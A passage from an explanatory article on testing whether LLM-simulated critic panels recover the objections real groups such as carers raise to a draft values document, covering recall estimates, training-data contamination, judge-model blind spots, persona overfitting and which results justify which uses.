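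The estimate also depends on the matching. If a more lenient judge decided that ten of the 30 were rewordings of common objections, the overall estimate would fall from 15% to 10%. And because the estimate is a share of mentions, it doesn't measure how many objections are missing or how serious they are. The missing 15% would almost certainly consist of rare objections, since a common one would have come up in 200 mentions, but there could be thirty or three hundred of them.

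If a developer applied the formula to the panel's own output, the result would describe only the model. Suppose the simulated critics made 200 mentions and only two were of objections raised once. The estimate would be 1%, which would mean that the model was likely to produce few new objections, but the carers might still have many.

Researchers who conduct interviews use a related idea called saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing anything new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes a way to check for it during or after a study. If the carers' interviews are still producing something new, the developer should continue them before grading the panel.

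### How the test can mislead

If the draft is already public, a model may have been trained on people's reactions to it, as may have happened with the federal regulations. An unpublished draft avoids most of this problem if the critics can't search the web. Kim and colleagues used early versions of the papers and blocked the publishers' websites, but blocking a website doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Even a new clause may resemble an old one that people have argued about online, so the test should include some clauses on subjects with little public debate.

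Someone asked to write three objections at home might get them from a chatbot, which would make the simulated panel look more human than it is. In Gusev's study, a detector flagged some ICLR reviews as written or edited by a model. Two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones did, by 4.5 percentage points in 2026 and 2027. Interviewing people aloud would prevent them from using a chatbot to answer.

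A judge from the same model family as the critics may share their blind spots. If the critics never mention who does the nursing, the judge may treat the daughter's objection as another version of "the clause ignores relatives" and credit the panel with finding it. Gusev had four models identify and match criticisms, and their estimates of the overlap between reviews of the same paper ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%. But the main comparisons went in the same direction with all four models, so comparisons are safer to rely on than exact scores. Using a judge from another company's model family is a sensible precaution, but Kohli's results suggest that it could still make many of the same mistakes. Members of the groups should have the final say on a sample of the matches.

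A developer can also easily tune the personas after seeing the answers. Suppose the developer notices the 20% for carers, adds "worried about who will do the nursing at night" to the carer personas, and runs the test again. The score will rise, but only because the developer has added what carers said to the personas. The revised personas need to be tested on new clauses and against the answers of new people.

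In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) limit any validation of a simulated consumer panel to a specific type of question, model version, set of prompts, population and time. A developer that switches to a newer model would therefore have to repeat at least part of the test.

### Which results would justify which use

To estimate how many people hold an objection, the developer would compare percentages instead of lists. The developer would need much larger random samples for this, because a percentage from a group of 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 points.

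A team that has collected enough real responses to correct a simulated panel might no longer need the panel. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares about 8,000 personas on each of two models with a survey of how Koreans use digital and AI services. Correcting the panels with 30% of the survey data cut their average error from 15–18 percentage points to 4–5, but using that 30% alone gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected panels were mainly useful when there were fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real responses.

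A correction can also make a panel more accurate on average but less accurate for a particular group. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which correcting the results for the whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5%. They recommend deciding for each segment of a population whether to trust the panel, correct it, or not use it. To trust it, the developer needs real people's answers to the question being studied, and must not have used those answers to design the panel.

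The table below applies the same approach to values documents. Before the test, the developer should decide what counts as "close", for example within ten percentage points.

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The panel finds serious objections that the writers missed | Using it to improve drafts before real people see them |
| The model does as well without personas | The same use, without the personas |
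| In every group, the panel's recall is close to the comparison sample's, including for severe objections | Using it to check small edits to similar clauses between consultations |
| Recall for one group is far below that of its comparison sample | Consulting that group directly, whatever the average |
| In every group, the panel's percentages are close to those of a new random sample | Rough estimates of opinion on similar questions, until the model or the population changes |
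| Any score, including a perfect one | No claim that anyone has consented to the document |
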